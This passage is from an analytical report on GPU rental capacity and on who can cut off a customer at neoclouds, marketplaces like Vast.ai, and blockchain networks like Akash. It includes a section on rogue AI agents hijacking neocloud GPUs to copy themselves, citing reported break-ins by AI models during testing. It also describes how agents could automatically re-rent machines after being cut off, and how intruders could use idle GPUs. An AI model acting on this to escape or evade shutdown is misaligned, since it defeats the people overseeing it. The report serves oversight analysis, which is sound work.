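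Neoclouds don't publish how many of their machines are vacant, so even a rough estimate of their spare capacity depends on assumptions. Suppose they operated 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including CoreWeave's. That fits the ownership estimates if neoclouds held a little over half of the chips that nobody has itemized by owner.

| Step | H100e |
| --- | --- |
| Running at neoclouds | 2,000,000 |
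| Available for short rentals, if 10% | 200,000 |
| Vacant short-term machines, if 5% | 10,000 |
| Under longer contracts | 1,800,000 |
| Contracts ending each month, if they last three years on average | 50,000 |
| Not renewed, if one in ten | 5,000 |
| Free in a given month | 15,000 |

The result is less than 1% of the neoclouds' chips, and about 1% of what Anthropic was using at the time. The total would be about 45,000 if the short-term share and the vacancy rate were both twice as high, and about 8,000 if both were half as high. Neoclouds have bought many more chips since then, but customers had reserved most of the new capacity before it was running.

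Even 15,000 H100e would fill nearly 1,900 nodes, so a customer who needs one node can probably find it after some searching, though at a higher price than a tenant with a long contract pays. A customer who needs a few thousand GPUs in one building would have much more trouble, because the vacant machines are spread over dozens of companies. A company the size of Anthropic would have to wait for new data centers or persuade other tenants to give up their contracts.

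The shortage is recent and could end quickly. Until late 2025, neoclouds had plenty of unsold GPUs and competed on price to rent them out. AI companies have been renewing contracts for older H100s and H200s even as they receive newer chips. If they let those contracts lapse, hundreds of thousands of GPUs could return to the market within a year or two. A fall in demand for AI would have a similar effect, and GlobalData warns that it could hurt chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders at once. Providers would then have idle machines and loans to repay, and would probably ask fewer questions of a customer that another cloud had turned away.

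Some capacity can also change hands during a shortage. SemiAnalysis heard of tenants subletting parts of their clusters, so a terminated customer might rent from another customer instead of a provider. A large termination also leaves machines vacant. If other companies moved to those machines, they would free up capacity at their old providers, which the terminated customer might then rent. Multi-year contracts would slow this process, but a shortage is still more likely to delay a wealthy customer than to stop it.

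### Who can switch off a tenant

Several companies may stand between a customer and the chip. SemiAnalysis explains that when a hyperscaler resells a neocloud's machines to an AI company, the neocloud gets a cheaper loan because of the hyperscaler's credit rating, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue. Other customers pay an inference provider instead of renting machines. An inference provider runs open-weight models for others and may itself rent from a neocloud.

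| Company | What it can switch off | Who else loses service | What it normally knows about the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landlord | Power to a building or hall | Every tenant there | Nothing beyond the neocloud's name |
| Neocloud | Servers or their network connection | Everyone using those servers | The reseller's name, and how busy the machines are |
| Reseller or hyperscaler | One customer's account | That customer's own users | Account details, payments and usage |
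| Inference provider | One user's access to a model | Nobody | Account details, and possibly the prompts |

The company closest to the user can cut that user off most precisely and is most likely to notice misuse. If it refuses to act, a government or a worried supplier can go to the next company up the chain, but that company may not know that the user exists and may have to cut off innocent customers too. A neocloud that shut down machines it rents to a hyperscaler, to reach one of the hyperscaler's customers, could also breach its contract.

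A chain of suppliers makes termination easier in one respect, because any company in the chain can cut the customer off, whereas a customer with a choice of providers can keep computing unless all of them refuse. If three companies in a chain each had an independent 50% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act would be 87.5%. Companies further up the chain are probably much less likely to act, because they know less about the customer.

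The largest tenants limit what the neocloud can see. According to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), frontier AI companies usually rent bare metal, meaning whole servers without the provider's software on top, and give the neocloud's staff at most read-only access to their systems. The neocloud can still disconnect the servers, since they are in its own data center, but it has little information for judging whether it should. It also has a financial reason not to. If the bank made its loan because of the tenant's contract, the neocloud may not be able to repay it without that income. Closing a small account, by contrast, costs almost nothing during a shortage, because another customer will rent the machine.

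Small and large providers probably also differ in how they handle complaints. Google's automated systems wrongly suspended Railway, which shows that a large provider can act quickly but also make mistakes. The closest evidence from neoclouds is how they handle reports of security flaws. Nanos and colleagues, who also work at SemiAnalysis, know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for such reports, and the rest offer at most a contact address. Azure and Google Cloud pay six-figure rewards for the most serious flaws and publish rules that protect people who report them. When Nanos and colleagues reported flaws they had found, one provider fixed a serious one within a week, but another needed several reminders over a few months. Some didn't reply, so the researchers contacted those providers' customers and investors.

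Reports about abusive customers differ from reports about flaws, but the same few engineers at a small company may handle both. A small provider has an advantage with its biggest tenants because it knows them from months of negotiation. It is most likely to miss abuse by customers who rent by the hour with a credit card.

### Sutskever's warning about rogue agents

An AI system might also break into a neocloud instead of renting from it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned of this after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, an article by the software company MindStudio, he wrote that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that the next AI agents that succeed in going rogue will try to take one over to run more copies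 of themselves. He urged neoclouds to improve their security substantially and asked companies with strong security models to help them.

The best evidence that neoclouds are vulnerable comes from Nanos and colleagues, who tested 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. At some providers they could see information about other customers, including banks, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency. At others they broke out of the software container meant to confine them and took control of the underlying machine. In the worst case, several small faults together let one customer run programs on another's machines, which the researchers demonstrated using two accounts of their own.

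The researchers needed no new discoveries, only published flaws, some more than three years old, and AI models that anyone could use. OpenAI's models had carried out a harder break-in at Hugging Face, so they could probably have exploited at least some of the same weaknesses. The number of inexperienced providers may also be growing, since the investor Sarah Guo has observed that many kinds of AI startups are becoming neoclouds, according to MindStudio. Attackers do get into companies of this sort. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists breaches in November at Lightning AI, which sells GPU time, and at the inference provider Fireworks, where the breach also affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

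However, the gap between neoclouds and large clouds is not uniform. An environment at Microsoft's Azure also failed one of the researchers' checks because its Nvidia driver was outdated, although Azure did much better than the weakest neocloud. Every provider with a reported flaw either confirmed a fix or let the researchers verify one within 90 days. Nanos and colleagues also checked whether AI had changed the number of software flaws becoming known, and found no clear effect in most of the statistics.

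The evidence about what rogue agents would do is weaker, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were not seeking hardware. Experts told Axios (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026) that this incident and a similar one at Anthropic came from preventable weaknesses in the test environments, where researchers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) counts breaking into and out of computer systems among the things AI has already done, but still called a full escape hypothetical in October. Sutskever's claim is therefore a prediction about motive as well as ability. The prediction is reasonable because more computing power would help with almost any goal, but no known AI system has yet taken over a cloud to copy itself.

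A GPU shortage would make it harder to rent from neoclouds, but it would do less to keep intruders out. Nanos and colleagues looked at one provider's monitoring system and saw that many rented GPUs were idle. An honest customer couldn't rent those GPUs, but an intruder could run programs on them, perhaps without slowing anyone's work enough to be noticed. This is most likely on shared servers with weak barriers between customers. The big clusters that frontier companies secure themselves should be harder to break into.

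Closing an account might not be enough to remove such an intruder. Some providers pass machines from one customer to the next without reinstalling everything, so programs may remain after the provider closes the account that brought them in. If the intruder controlled the neocloud's management system, the provider's commands might not work. The neocloud's staff or its landlord could still cut the power, but that would stop every other customer in the building.

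## Peer-to-peer GPU rental marketplaces

Unlike a neocloud, a rental marketplace needs no machines of its own, because the owners keep theirs at home or in a data center. Jake Cannell founded Vast.ai in 2016, and the company calls itself the world's largest GPU marketplace. According to its *Press Kit*, it was founded on the thesis that "whoever controls compute controls AI" and that this power should stay distributed. Sastry and colleagues start from much the same premise about who controls AI, but they propose compute as a chokepoint, which Cannell wanted to prevent.

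### One rental from listing to payout

To rent out a machine on Vast.ai, its owner, or host, opens an account, completes an identity check, signs a hosting agreement and installs the company's software, according to Vast.ai's page for hosts, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. The host then sets a price and a maximum rental length. The machine needs its own public internet address because customers connect to it directly. It must also be free of other work, and a host who uses it for gaming or mining will fail Vast.ai's verification.

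Vast.ai's verification automatically tests a machine's memory, drivers, network connection and speed on typical AI work. A new machine starts with a reliability score of 60% and usually reaches 90% within a few days if it stays online. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee the "verified" label, since the algorithm also factors in customer demand and favors data center chips and machines with eight high-end cards. A machine can lose the label if Vast.ai detects hardware faults or abuse.

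A customer adds at least $5 of credit and searches by chip, memory, price or location. Each result is an offer of some or all of the GPUs in one machine. On-demand customers pay the host's price and keep the GPUs until the rental reaches its maximum length. Customers who pay in advance for a longer period get a discount. The cheapest option is to bid for an interruptible rental, which pauses when somebody bids more or an on-demand customer wants the machine.

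The customer also picks the software, which the host's machine usually loads in seconds as a container, a package that runs separately from everything else on the machine. *Vast.ai*, a review for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, describes renting a container in Czechia on a machine whose owner they could not identify, because Vast.ai showed the country but not the owner's name. They found reliability unpredictable and concluded that the platform mainly suits individual developers and hobbyists.

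Vast.ai charges for GPUs by the second and charges separately for storage and data transfer. When a customer's credit runs out, the container stops but the customer's data stays on the host's disk, according to *Billing*, a company help page from January 2025. Vast.ai holds hosts' earnings until the pay period closes and sends them the following Friday through services such as PayPal or Wise. New hosts wait about two weeks for their first payout.

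### Other kinds of marketplace

Runpod also rents GPUs by the second, but it is closer to a neocloud, with its machines in partners' data centers. It had annual recurring revenue of more than $325 million in October 2026 (Sean, 2026, *What Does Runpod Do?*), and investors had valued it at $1 billion that June (Dina, 2026, *Runpod hits $1bn valuation on $100M raise*). That revenue comes to about $37,000 an hour, enough to rent about 19,000 H100s around the clock at $1.99 an hour each, the lowest H100 price that overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* found at Runpod in November. The real fleet is a mix of chips, so this gives only a sense of scale.

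Salad runs customers' containers on idle gaming PCs. AIMultiple counts 33 GPU models on Salad and 33 combinations of model and number of GPUs, so each model is offered with only one number of GPUs, as one would expect from PCs with one card each.

SF Compute works more like a commodities exchange, where customers buy time on a cluster for particular dates and can resell what they don't need. A newer company, Computable, held a sealed-bid auction for H100 nodes by the week from August 2026 to January 2027. In *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need*, Computable promises a standing offer to buy back unused weeks. Resale complicates customer checks because the company that pays for the machines may not be the one that uses them.

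Nvidia also runs a service that introduces customers to cloud companies. Under its *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, Nvidia is not a party to any resulting contract. Nvidia could refuse to introduce a customer, but only the cloud company could end the rental.

### Machines on offer

In March 2026 Vast.ai had nearly 20,000 GPUs in 5,000 machines from over 1,000 hosts, according to the company's *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* (2026). The company's press kit lists only 350 hosts, but that figure is probably out of date, because Sacra, a research firm, gives the same number alongside an apparently older total of 17,000 GPUs. Even if every GPU on Vast.ai were as fast as an H100, the marketplace would hold about 0.1% of the computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

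Most of the GPUs are probably slower than that. *Vast.ai's 2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 machines had RTX 5090s, Nvidia's top gaming card, by the end of 2025. Vast.ai has exact counts for every chip, divided into data center and "community" machines. According to *GPU Market Metrics*, only hosts can see these counts, so everyone else has to count offers. The table combines Basu's figures for May, from *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), with overfeed.news' figures for November.

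| Chip | Offers, May 31 | Offers, November 14 | Median hourly price, May 31 | Typical hourly price, November 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 3090 (gaming) | 64 | 30 | $0.34 | $0.20 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 64 | 39 | $1.20 | $0.67 |
| H100 SXM (data center) | 10 | 4 | $4.18 | $2.84 |

These counts are a poor guide to the number of machines because one machine can appear in several offers, and the count of exactly 64 for both gaming cards looks like a limit on search results. CCIR's *Vast.ai Observatory* (2026) found 1,762 offers for 12 chip models on May 3, or about 147 per model. The November data show 52 offers for H100s and newer data center chips. If each offer had eight GPUs, the total would be 416 GPUs, or roughly 600 H100e, though the tracker may have missed some offers.

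Vast.ai also doesn't publish how many of its machines are full eight-GPU nodes. Its 5,000 machines hold 20,000 GPUs, an average of four each, so at most about 2,100 can have eight or more. Some of those hold gaming cards, which lack the fast links that join the GPUs in an H100 node. Spheron, a competitor, points out that the SXM version of the H100 comes on a board made for eight GPUs, so almost all the hosts who offer it are data centers. Vast.ai works with more than 40 data centers and can arrange clusters of linked nodes on request.

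The machines best suited to a large model therefore tend to belong to the owners that are easiest to find. People who rent out machines from home mostly supply gaming cards, over much slower internet connections. CCIR finds two distinct groups on Vast.ai, homes with connections of about one gigabit per second and data centers with several gigabits per second.

### What the platform can stop

Vast.ai can stop a running job without the machine owner's help, because its software on the machine can halt and delete a container on command. It can also block a customer's account, which ends access to every machine on the platform. Although the machines belong to more than 1,000 owners, a single company can therefore refuse a customer access to all of them, which restores some of the concentration lost when GPUs are spread among small owners.

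Stopping a job achieves little if the account stays open, because the customer can start the same container on another machine within seconds. Software can do this without a person. Vast.ai's home page, *Rent GPUs*, advertises the platform as a place where AI agents "autonomously design, procure, and optimize their own compute", through the same programming interface that human developers use. An agent with an account key and some credit could replace each container as fast as Vast.ai removed it, so Vast.ai would have to disable the key or the account to stop it.

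Vast.ai can also act against hosts by withdrawing their verified label, restricting their listings or withholding unpaid earnings. But its control over a machine depends on software that the host agreed to install. The host owns the machine and can end that control by taking it off Vast.ai and using it for something else.

An owner and a customer can also make a private deal. Fluidstack's *Non-Circumvention Policy* restricts such deals between its customers and suppliers, unless they already had a contract for similar services. A company can enforce a rule like this in court if it finds out about the deal, but it can't switch off a machine it doesn't control.

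Vast.ai publishes stricter identity rules for hosts than for customers. Hosts must complete an identity check, but the customer instructions on the home page mention no such check, only adding credit and getting an account key. Customers can pay by card through Stripe, or in cryptocurrency through Coinbase or Crypto.com. The stricter rules for hosts probably have more to do with payments than with preventing misuse, since Vast.ai pays hosts and must report many US hosts' earnings to the tax authorities. TensorDock, another marketplace, also has separate agreements for hosts and customers. Anyone who signs up there for a company must declare that they have the authority to do so, but the declaration doesn't verify that authority.

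Vast.ai would struggle to check each customer by hand, so any checks would have to be mostly automatic. More than 19,000 people signed up in February 2026, compared with about 700 a year earlier, and over 14,000 customers were paying each month. The company's revenue had only just passed $1 million a month.

### The Pearl mining boom

A project can also gather GPUs without a marketplace by paying people to contribute them. Pearl is a cryptocurrency that gives newly created coins to "miners", the people who lend it computing power. Miners earn the coins by multiplying grids of numbers, the same basic operation that AI models use. Pearl's promoters said that this work would also run AI, but Basu found that it didn't. The main mining program appeared to contain no code for running AI models, and the network accepted random numbers as valid work.

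Basu estimated the network's size from its total speed, which was 24 quintillion attempts per second at the end of May 2026. One RTX 3090 makes roughly 75 trillion attempts per second, so reaching that speed would take about 320,000 cards. At 350 watts each, they would draw 112 megawatts.

The result measures speed, so it doesn't show how many GPUs there were. Basu also sorted 8,012 workers (mining software's term for connected machines or cards) into bands by speed. If each worker ran at the middle of its band, the average was about 150 trillion attempts per second, twice the figure for one RTX 3090. At that average, the network would have had about 160,000 workers. Power use was probably also below 112 megawatts, because newer chips do more work per watt.

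An H100 makes 500 to 700 trillion attempts per second in Basu's classification, so the whole network did the work of 34,000 to 48,000 H100s. That is at least twice the neoclouds' spare capacity in a month, roughly estimated at 15,000 H100e, but only about 0.2% of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. At a coin price of $0.76, miners received about $1.6 million a day, or roughly $1.70 an hour for each H100's worth of work, which was less than large AI customers were paying for real H100s.

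The GPUs were concentrated among a few miners. The 8,012 workers belonged to the 15 largest miners in one mining pool, an average of more than 500 each. These miners are businesses or serious hobbyists, and the sample leaves out smaller ones. Around 96% of the workers ran at the speed of gaming cards or similar hardware.

On Vast.ai, the median rent of an RTX 3090 had stayed near $0.15 an hour for six months before the main program for mining Pearl became publicly available on May 15. Within two weeks, the rent rose 90%, from $0.145 to $0.276. The share of RTX 3090s in use had already climbed from 57% to 77% after Pearl launched in about March, and it passed 95% within days of the program's release.

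The 90% figure applies only to the RTX 3090. Basu puts the average rise in rents for budget GPUs at 38%, with use rising from 57% to 94%. To separate the effect of mining from general demand for AI, Basu subtracted the 15% rise in rents for data center GPUs, which miners used much less, and attributed the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl.

This subtraction is valid only if the two groups' prices would have moved together without Pearl, and they probably wouldn't have. The RTX 3090's price stayed flat through most of the rise in H100 contract prices that SemiAnalysis recorded up to March, so the 23 points are a weak estimate. The flat price also makes AI demand a less likely cause of the jump in May, because months of strong demand for H100s had barely affected the cheaper card.

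Some evidence counts against Basu's account of why miners joined. Basu calculated that mining on a rented RTX 3090 roughly broke even at $0.76 a coin, but an eight-hour trial cost $5.70 in rent and earned coins worth about $0.95. The coin had briefly reached $1.70 on May 28, so many miners may have been betting that its price would rise. By November the typical rent of an RTX 3090 had fallen to about $0.20. This is consistent with a fading mining boom, but H100 rents on Vast.ai had also fallen. Given the timing, mining very likely caused much of the jump in May, but its exact share is uncertain.

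Pearl shows that GPU owners respond quickly to a better offer. In a video Basu cites, one miner reported earning $220 a day after moving five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl. The network reached its end-of-May size in at most about three months, though Basu doesn't track its growth week by week. Someone who wanted the same amount of computing power for an AI system would have needed to offer owners about as much as Pearl did, close to $600 million a year at the June coin price.

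Their job would also have been harder to distribute. Each Pearl worker could run alone with less than 4 gigabytes of memory, whereas a large AI model needs far more memory and often several GPUs working together.

Vast.ai could have done little to stop the mining. Basu estimates that the mining used about 740 of the platform's machines, which would have been a few percent of the mining network even if each had eight GPUs. Nearly all the network's other GPUs were outside Vast.ai, so closing Vast.ai accounts would not have affected them.

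## Blockchain-based compute networks

A single company runs the Vast.ai marketplace, so it can shut a customer out of every machine listed there. Blockchain compute networks are meant to work without such a company. Orders and payments go through a blockchain maintained by computers called validators. The GPUs still belong to ordinary owners, who run customers' programs much as Vast.ai's hosts do.

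### How a lease works on Akash

Akash, which launched in 2020, rents out general computing power as well as GPUs. A customer specifies the software to run, the hardware it needs and the most they will pay, then submits this request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about 5 ACT, a token worth one US dollar each. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the request opens an order on the marketplace for about five minutes.

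Machine owners, whom Akash calls providers, watch for new orders and usually bid within two minutes. Each bid includes a price and reserves the hardware until the customer chooses. According to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*, providers must also put down a deposit with each bid, which they get back when the bid closes. Anyone on the network can publicly vouch for a provider, and customers can choose to accept bids only from providers vouched for by someone they trust.

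When the customer accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease with the price and the provider's address. The customer then sends the provider detailed instructions, called the manifest, without going through the blockchain. The provider's machine downloads the software and starts it in a container, typically within a minute.

The blockchain adds a block about every six seconds, and each time the provider receives a small payment from the deposit. For a GPU at $2.35 an hour, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026, the minimum deposit would last a little over two hours. The customer can top it up at any time. If the deposit runs out, the lease closes and the containers stop immediately. The customer can close the lease early and get the remainder back. The provider can close it too, though Akash describes this as rare.

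These records are public, so an investigator can see which account rents from which provider and at what price. Outsiders can't see this at AWS. But the account is identified only by a string of characters, and the manifest isn't on the blockchain.

After a provider closes a lease, the customer can still place a new order, or have software place it. Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* for Akash describes AkashGuard, which won third place in a hackathon track in February 2026. The program checks a customer's services every 30 seconds and has an AI model diagnose any failure. If the model's confidence is above 70%, the program closes the lease, places a new order, accepts a bid and waits until the replacement is running. At Akash's usual speeds, this could take about four minutes. AkashGuard's developers built it to repair faults, but a similar program could respond the same way when a provider ends a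 lease, if another provider had a suitable GPU and the customer kept a copy of the data elsewhere.

### Paying owners in tokens

Akash's providers earn money mainly when customers rent their machines. Other networks, including io.net, Aethir and Render, also reward owners with newly created tokens for making machines available. *Decentralised Compute*, a Decentralised.co article that favors such networks, explains that tokens attract the first owners to a marketplace, since customers avoid one with few GPUs and owners avoid one with few customers. The network can pay more for scarce types of GPU or for machines in poorly served regions, and reduce the rewards once there are enough customers.

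Bittensor extends this idea to many markets at once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, an academic survey (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a collection of "subnets", each with an owner who sets its rules. Validators score the suppliers in a subnet, and the blockchain distributes Bittensor's tokens according to the scores.

One subnet is Targon, a cloud that the company Manifold Labs runs on strangers' machines. About every 72 minutes, its validators look up the available money, the target number of machines of each type and the target payment for them. They then calculate each machine's contribution, according to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026). The blockchain averages the validators' figures, giving more weight to validators with more tokens at stake, and pays the owners. The targets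 come from Targon's own service, so Manifold Labs has a lot of influence over what owners earn even though a blockchain makes the payments.

Akash has also subsidized its providers. In late 2025 it returned 1.6 million AKT, its main token, to the community treasury because providers had not used all the incentives it had set aside, according to Javed's *Q4 2025 Report*. Subsidies like these can increase supply quickly, as Pearl's coin rewards did, but owners who earn tokens for idle GPUs have a reason to register GPUs that don't exist.

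### Checking that a GPU exists and did the work

An Akash customer who rents a bad machine will usually notice and can close the lease, but when a network pays for idle machines, there is no customer to notice a bad one. Owners can also cheat on real jobs, for example by running a smaller model than the customer paid for. Allen and colleagues add that if a network pays extra for well-connected machines, an owner could list one machine as several small ones to collect more.

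The most direct check on a job is to repeat it on a second machine and compare the results, but this works badly on GPUs. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) explains that two GPUs can both run a job correctly and still give slightly different results. Computers round numbers, and GPUs don't always add them in the same order. If a computer that keeps four significant digits adds 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. In a language model, a difference like this can change the next word and therefore the rest of the answer.

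Allen and colleagues describe two systems that address the problem. One, called Verde, makes every GPU add numbers in the same order, so honest results match exactly. The other lets the GPUs work normally and accepts small differences, within limits measured for each type of operation.

If two machines still disagree, a referee can settle the dispute without repeating the whole job. Each machine commits to a record of its memory after every step. The referee compares the two records at the halfway point. If they match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. By halving the remaining steps each time, the referee can find the disputed step in a million-step job with about 20 comparisons, and then has to carry out only that step.

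Repeating every job would roughly double the network's costs, so Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, work out how few jobs it needs to repeat. In their design, the network holds back each payment for several days. It picks jobs for checking at random, only after the owner has delivered the results. An owner who gets caught cheating loses all the pay still held back. Cheating is unprofitable if

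*p* × *d* × *E* ≥ *g*

where *p* is the chance that the network checks the job, *d* is the chance that a check exposes a cheat, *E* is the pay held back and *g* is what the owner gains by cheating.

The network holds back more pay from a busier owner, so it can check a smaller share of that owner's jobs, and the number of checks per day stays the same however many jobs the owner does. In Lin and Zhang's example, the network holds pay for seven days, a check is assumed to expose 90% of cheats, and the gain from cheating is assumed to equal the full price of the job. With a safety factor of two, the network needs 2 ÷ (0.9 × 7), or about 0.32, checks per owner per day. For an owner who does 2,000 jobs a day, that is one job in 6,300.

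The checks must almost never flag honest work as cheating. If honest owners will tolerate losing 1% of their income to false accusations, a check can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of honest jobs. Above that limit, no rate of checking both deters cheats and keeps honest owners. The limit may be hard to meet, because honest GPUs sometimes produce different outputs for the same job. These results come from a simplified model in which owners care only about money.

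Spot checks show whether an owner did a job correctly, but they are weak evidence that the owner has every GPU they claim. A network can send test jobs to idle machines, but unless the tests arrive at the same time, an owner might use one real GPU to run the tests for several that don't exist.

Hardware attestation is better suited to this problem. Some data center processors and GPUs contain secret keys that nobody can copy in normal use. The chip uses its key to sign a report identifying the hardware and, for a processor, the software it started. Others can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. On Targon, a machine must pass this check before its encrypted disk will unlock, and again about every 72 minutes. In each later check, the report must contain a new random number, so the machine's owner can't reuse an old report. Targon immediately stops sending work to a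 machine that fails.

Boniardi and colleagues point out that attestation excludes most of the consumer hardware such networks could otherwise use, because gaming cards lack these features. Attestation is also less reliable when a stranger has physical possession of the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, calls this physical security brittle and reports that in 2025 somebody built hardware to exploit its weaknesses. Patidar and colleagues assume that a machine's owner may be malicious and has full physical control of it, but that Intel's and Nvidia's protections will still hold.

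### Advertised and paid capacity

Allen and colleagues call for independent measurements of these networks, because few exist. The networks' own GPU counts don't reliably show how many GPUs a customer can rent. Around the end of 2024, Decentralised.co reported that io.net had over 300,000 verified GPUs and earned more than $25,000 a day, or about eight cents a day per GPU. Before the Pearl boom, even an old RTX 3090 gaming card cost about $0.15 an hour to rent on Vast.ai. At that price, io.net's earnings would have paid for about 7,000 such cards running around the clock, or roughly 2% of the GPUs it advertised.

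Aethir advertised more than 40,000 GPUs, including over 4,000 H100s. Adding the networks' totals would count some GPUs twice, because Render and Akash also offered theirs through io.net.

Akash Network makes more modest claims, reporting more than 1,000 GPUs in 2025, with 60% in use on average. In about May 2026, the news site index.vn gave second-hand figures of 61 active providers and 217 available GPUs, but did not make clear whether the 217 included GPUs already in use.

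Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested Akash independently for *Akash Network*, a SemiAnalysis review. They found 64 active providers listed but could not rent an H100 or H200 from any of them. They then requested an RTX 4090, a gaming card, and gave up after a few hours without a bid. They concluded that Akash was basically not ready for any workload.

Customers' spending is a better measure than the number of machines, because fake or idle GPUs don't add to it. By early 2026, Akash had taken in a total of about $5 million from customers, according to Javed. Pearl's miners earned that much in a little over three days at the June coin price. Counting leases can also mislead. New leases on Akash rose 27% to 43,540 in the first quarter of 2026, while lease revenue fell 45%, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that cites the research firm Messari.

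Livepeer's *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs* reports that customers paid its network, which processes video and increasingly runs AI models, a record $257,300 in the first quarter of 2026. The table shows how many H100s each network's income would rent full-time at $2.35 an hour.

| Network | GPUs reported | Income from customers | Equivalent in rented H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| io.net | Over 300,000 | $25,000 a day, around the end of 2024 | 440 |
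| Aethir | Over 40,000 | No comparable figure | – |
| Akash | Over 1,000 | $13,000 on its best day, February 2025 | 230 |
| Livepeer | No comparable figure | About $2,900 a day, early 2026 | 50 |

The income of the three networks with available figures corresponds to renting about 720 H100s, or less than 0.004% of the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The figures are from different dates, and these networks usually charge less than conventional clouds. But even if they charged a tenth as much, in line with io.net's claim of 90% savings, the total would be about 7,200 H100s, roughly half of what neoclouds might have free in a given month.

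Axe Compute, a listed company that holds Aethir's token, expects far more revenue. It forecasts $696 million a year once all its signed contracts are running, according to Quartr's *Axe Compute (AGPU) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. That would rent about 34,000 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour each. But Axe Compute collects prepayments under signed contracts and was completing a $260 million GPU cluster in 2026, so its business resembles a neocloud's. A government that wanted to cut off one of its customers would know which company to contact.

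### What encryption hides from the machine's owner

The owner of an ordinary machine can read a customer's data while a program is using it. Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, acknowledges in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that customers previously relied on providers' reputations, security audits and the assumption that providers had neither the time nor a reason to look.

Confidential computing removes much of this access. The processor encrypts the customer's part of the memory, so neither the machine's operating system nor its administrators can read it. Recent Nvidia data center GPUs can protect their own memory too. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute* estimates that encrypting memory slows a program by about 1% to 5%, with possibly more slowdown for the GPU. A customer can check that the protection is on by asking the machine for a signed report, much as Targon does.

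Akash still calls the feature experimental. The software package that starts the job must be publicly available, but the customer can load a private model or private data afterwards. The owner of an encrypted machine can't read the prompts, the answers or a privately loaded model's weights, but can still see which hardware the customer rents, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. The owner can probably also tell from the manifest which public software started the job.

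This makes it harder to decide whether to cut off a customer. The owner still has some of the billing and usage data that Heim and colleagues thought could reveal a training run, but can't look inside the job to check a complaint. If someone reports that a customer is running a stolen model, the owner has to either end the lease on suspicion or let it continue.

Encryption doesn't prevent the owner from ending the job by switching off the machine, which is always possible. Patidar and colleagues explicitly exclude this from the threats that Targon protects against. Targon's software automatically restarts the job on another machine if one is available, but if the job's memory existed only on the first machine, the work since its last saved copy is lost.

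### Who can still stop a job

Supporters want these networks partly because conventional clouds can refuse customers. Decentralised.co notes that cloud companies have already suspended services over content rules and outside pressure, and expects similar limits on AI. On a decentralized network, each machine's owner decides separately whether to accept a job. Developers can rent without lengthy identity or credit checks, and AI agents could one day negotiate and pay for their own machines without a person's approval. A lease on a blockchain can also fix the price in advance. Decentralised.co cites developers whose providers raised prices by over 600% after the developers published their apps' revenue.

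After attacks on data centers in the Persian Gulf, Javed, an Akash supporter, argued that GPUs in homes in several countries would keep running if one region lost power or came under attack. To build such a network, Akash has begun signing up owners of high-end gaming and workstation cards through a program called Homenode.

Allen and colleagues reply that people confuse an agent's ability to pay with independence from human control. A cryptocurrency wallet lets an AI agent rent machines automatically, but the machines' operators can still shut them down. Conventional payment systems can also make automatic payments. Allen and colleagues grant that a blockchain can make payments harder to block, and they count unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers researchers should study.

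Both sides have a point, because a blockchain protects the order and the payment but has no control over the machine. Several parties can still interfere with a job on a network like Akash:

| Who | What they can do | What the customer can do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine's owner | Close the lease or switch off the machine | Order again from another owner |
| Data center or internet provider | Cut the power or connection | Order from an owner elsewhere |
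| Company behind the website | Block a login or a card payment | Use the command-line software and a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Issuer of a payment token | Freeze the customer's tokens | Pay with another token the network accepts |
| Network's governors | Change the rules for orders and payments | Open a new account or leave the network |

The token issuer's power depends on how the network handles payments. Akash used to accept USDC, a dollar token issued by Circle, which can freeze an account's holdings. In March 2026 Akash switched to ACT, which the network's software creates by destroying AKT of equal value. No outside company issues ACT, but a safety mechanism can pause the creation of new tokens. During a pause, customers can add AKT to their deposits to keep existing jobs running.

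That switch, which took effect after a network vote approved it, also shows how much a network's governors can change. Akash has also decided to leave its own blockchain for Solana, a larger one, after inviting proposals from more than 15 blockchain foundations. BlockEden.xyz's *Akash Network Ditches Cosmos SDK, Eyes Solana as New Home* gives late 2026 as the target date. People who can replace a network's payment system and blockchain could in principle add a rule that refuses certain accounts. Without identity checks, such a rule would be easy to evade, since a new account costs almost nothing. A hosting company could also remove some of the computers that run the blockchain, but the others might keep it going.

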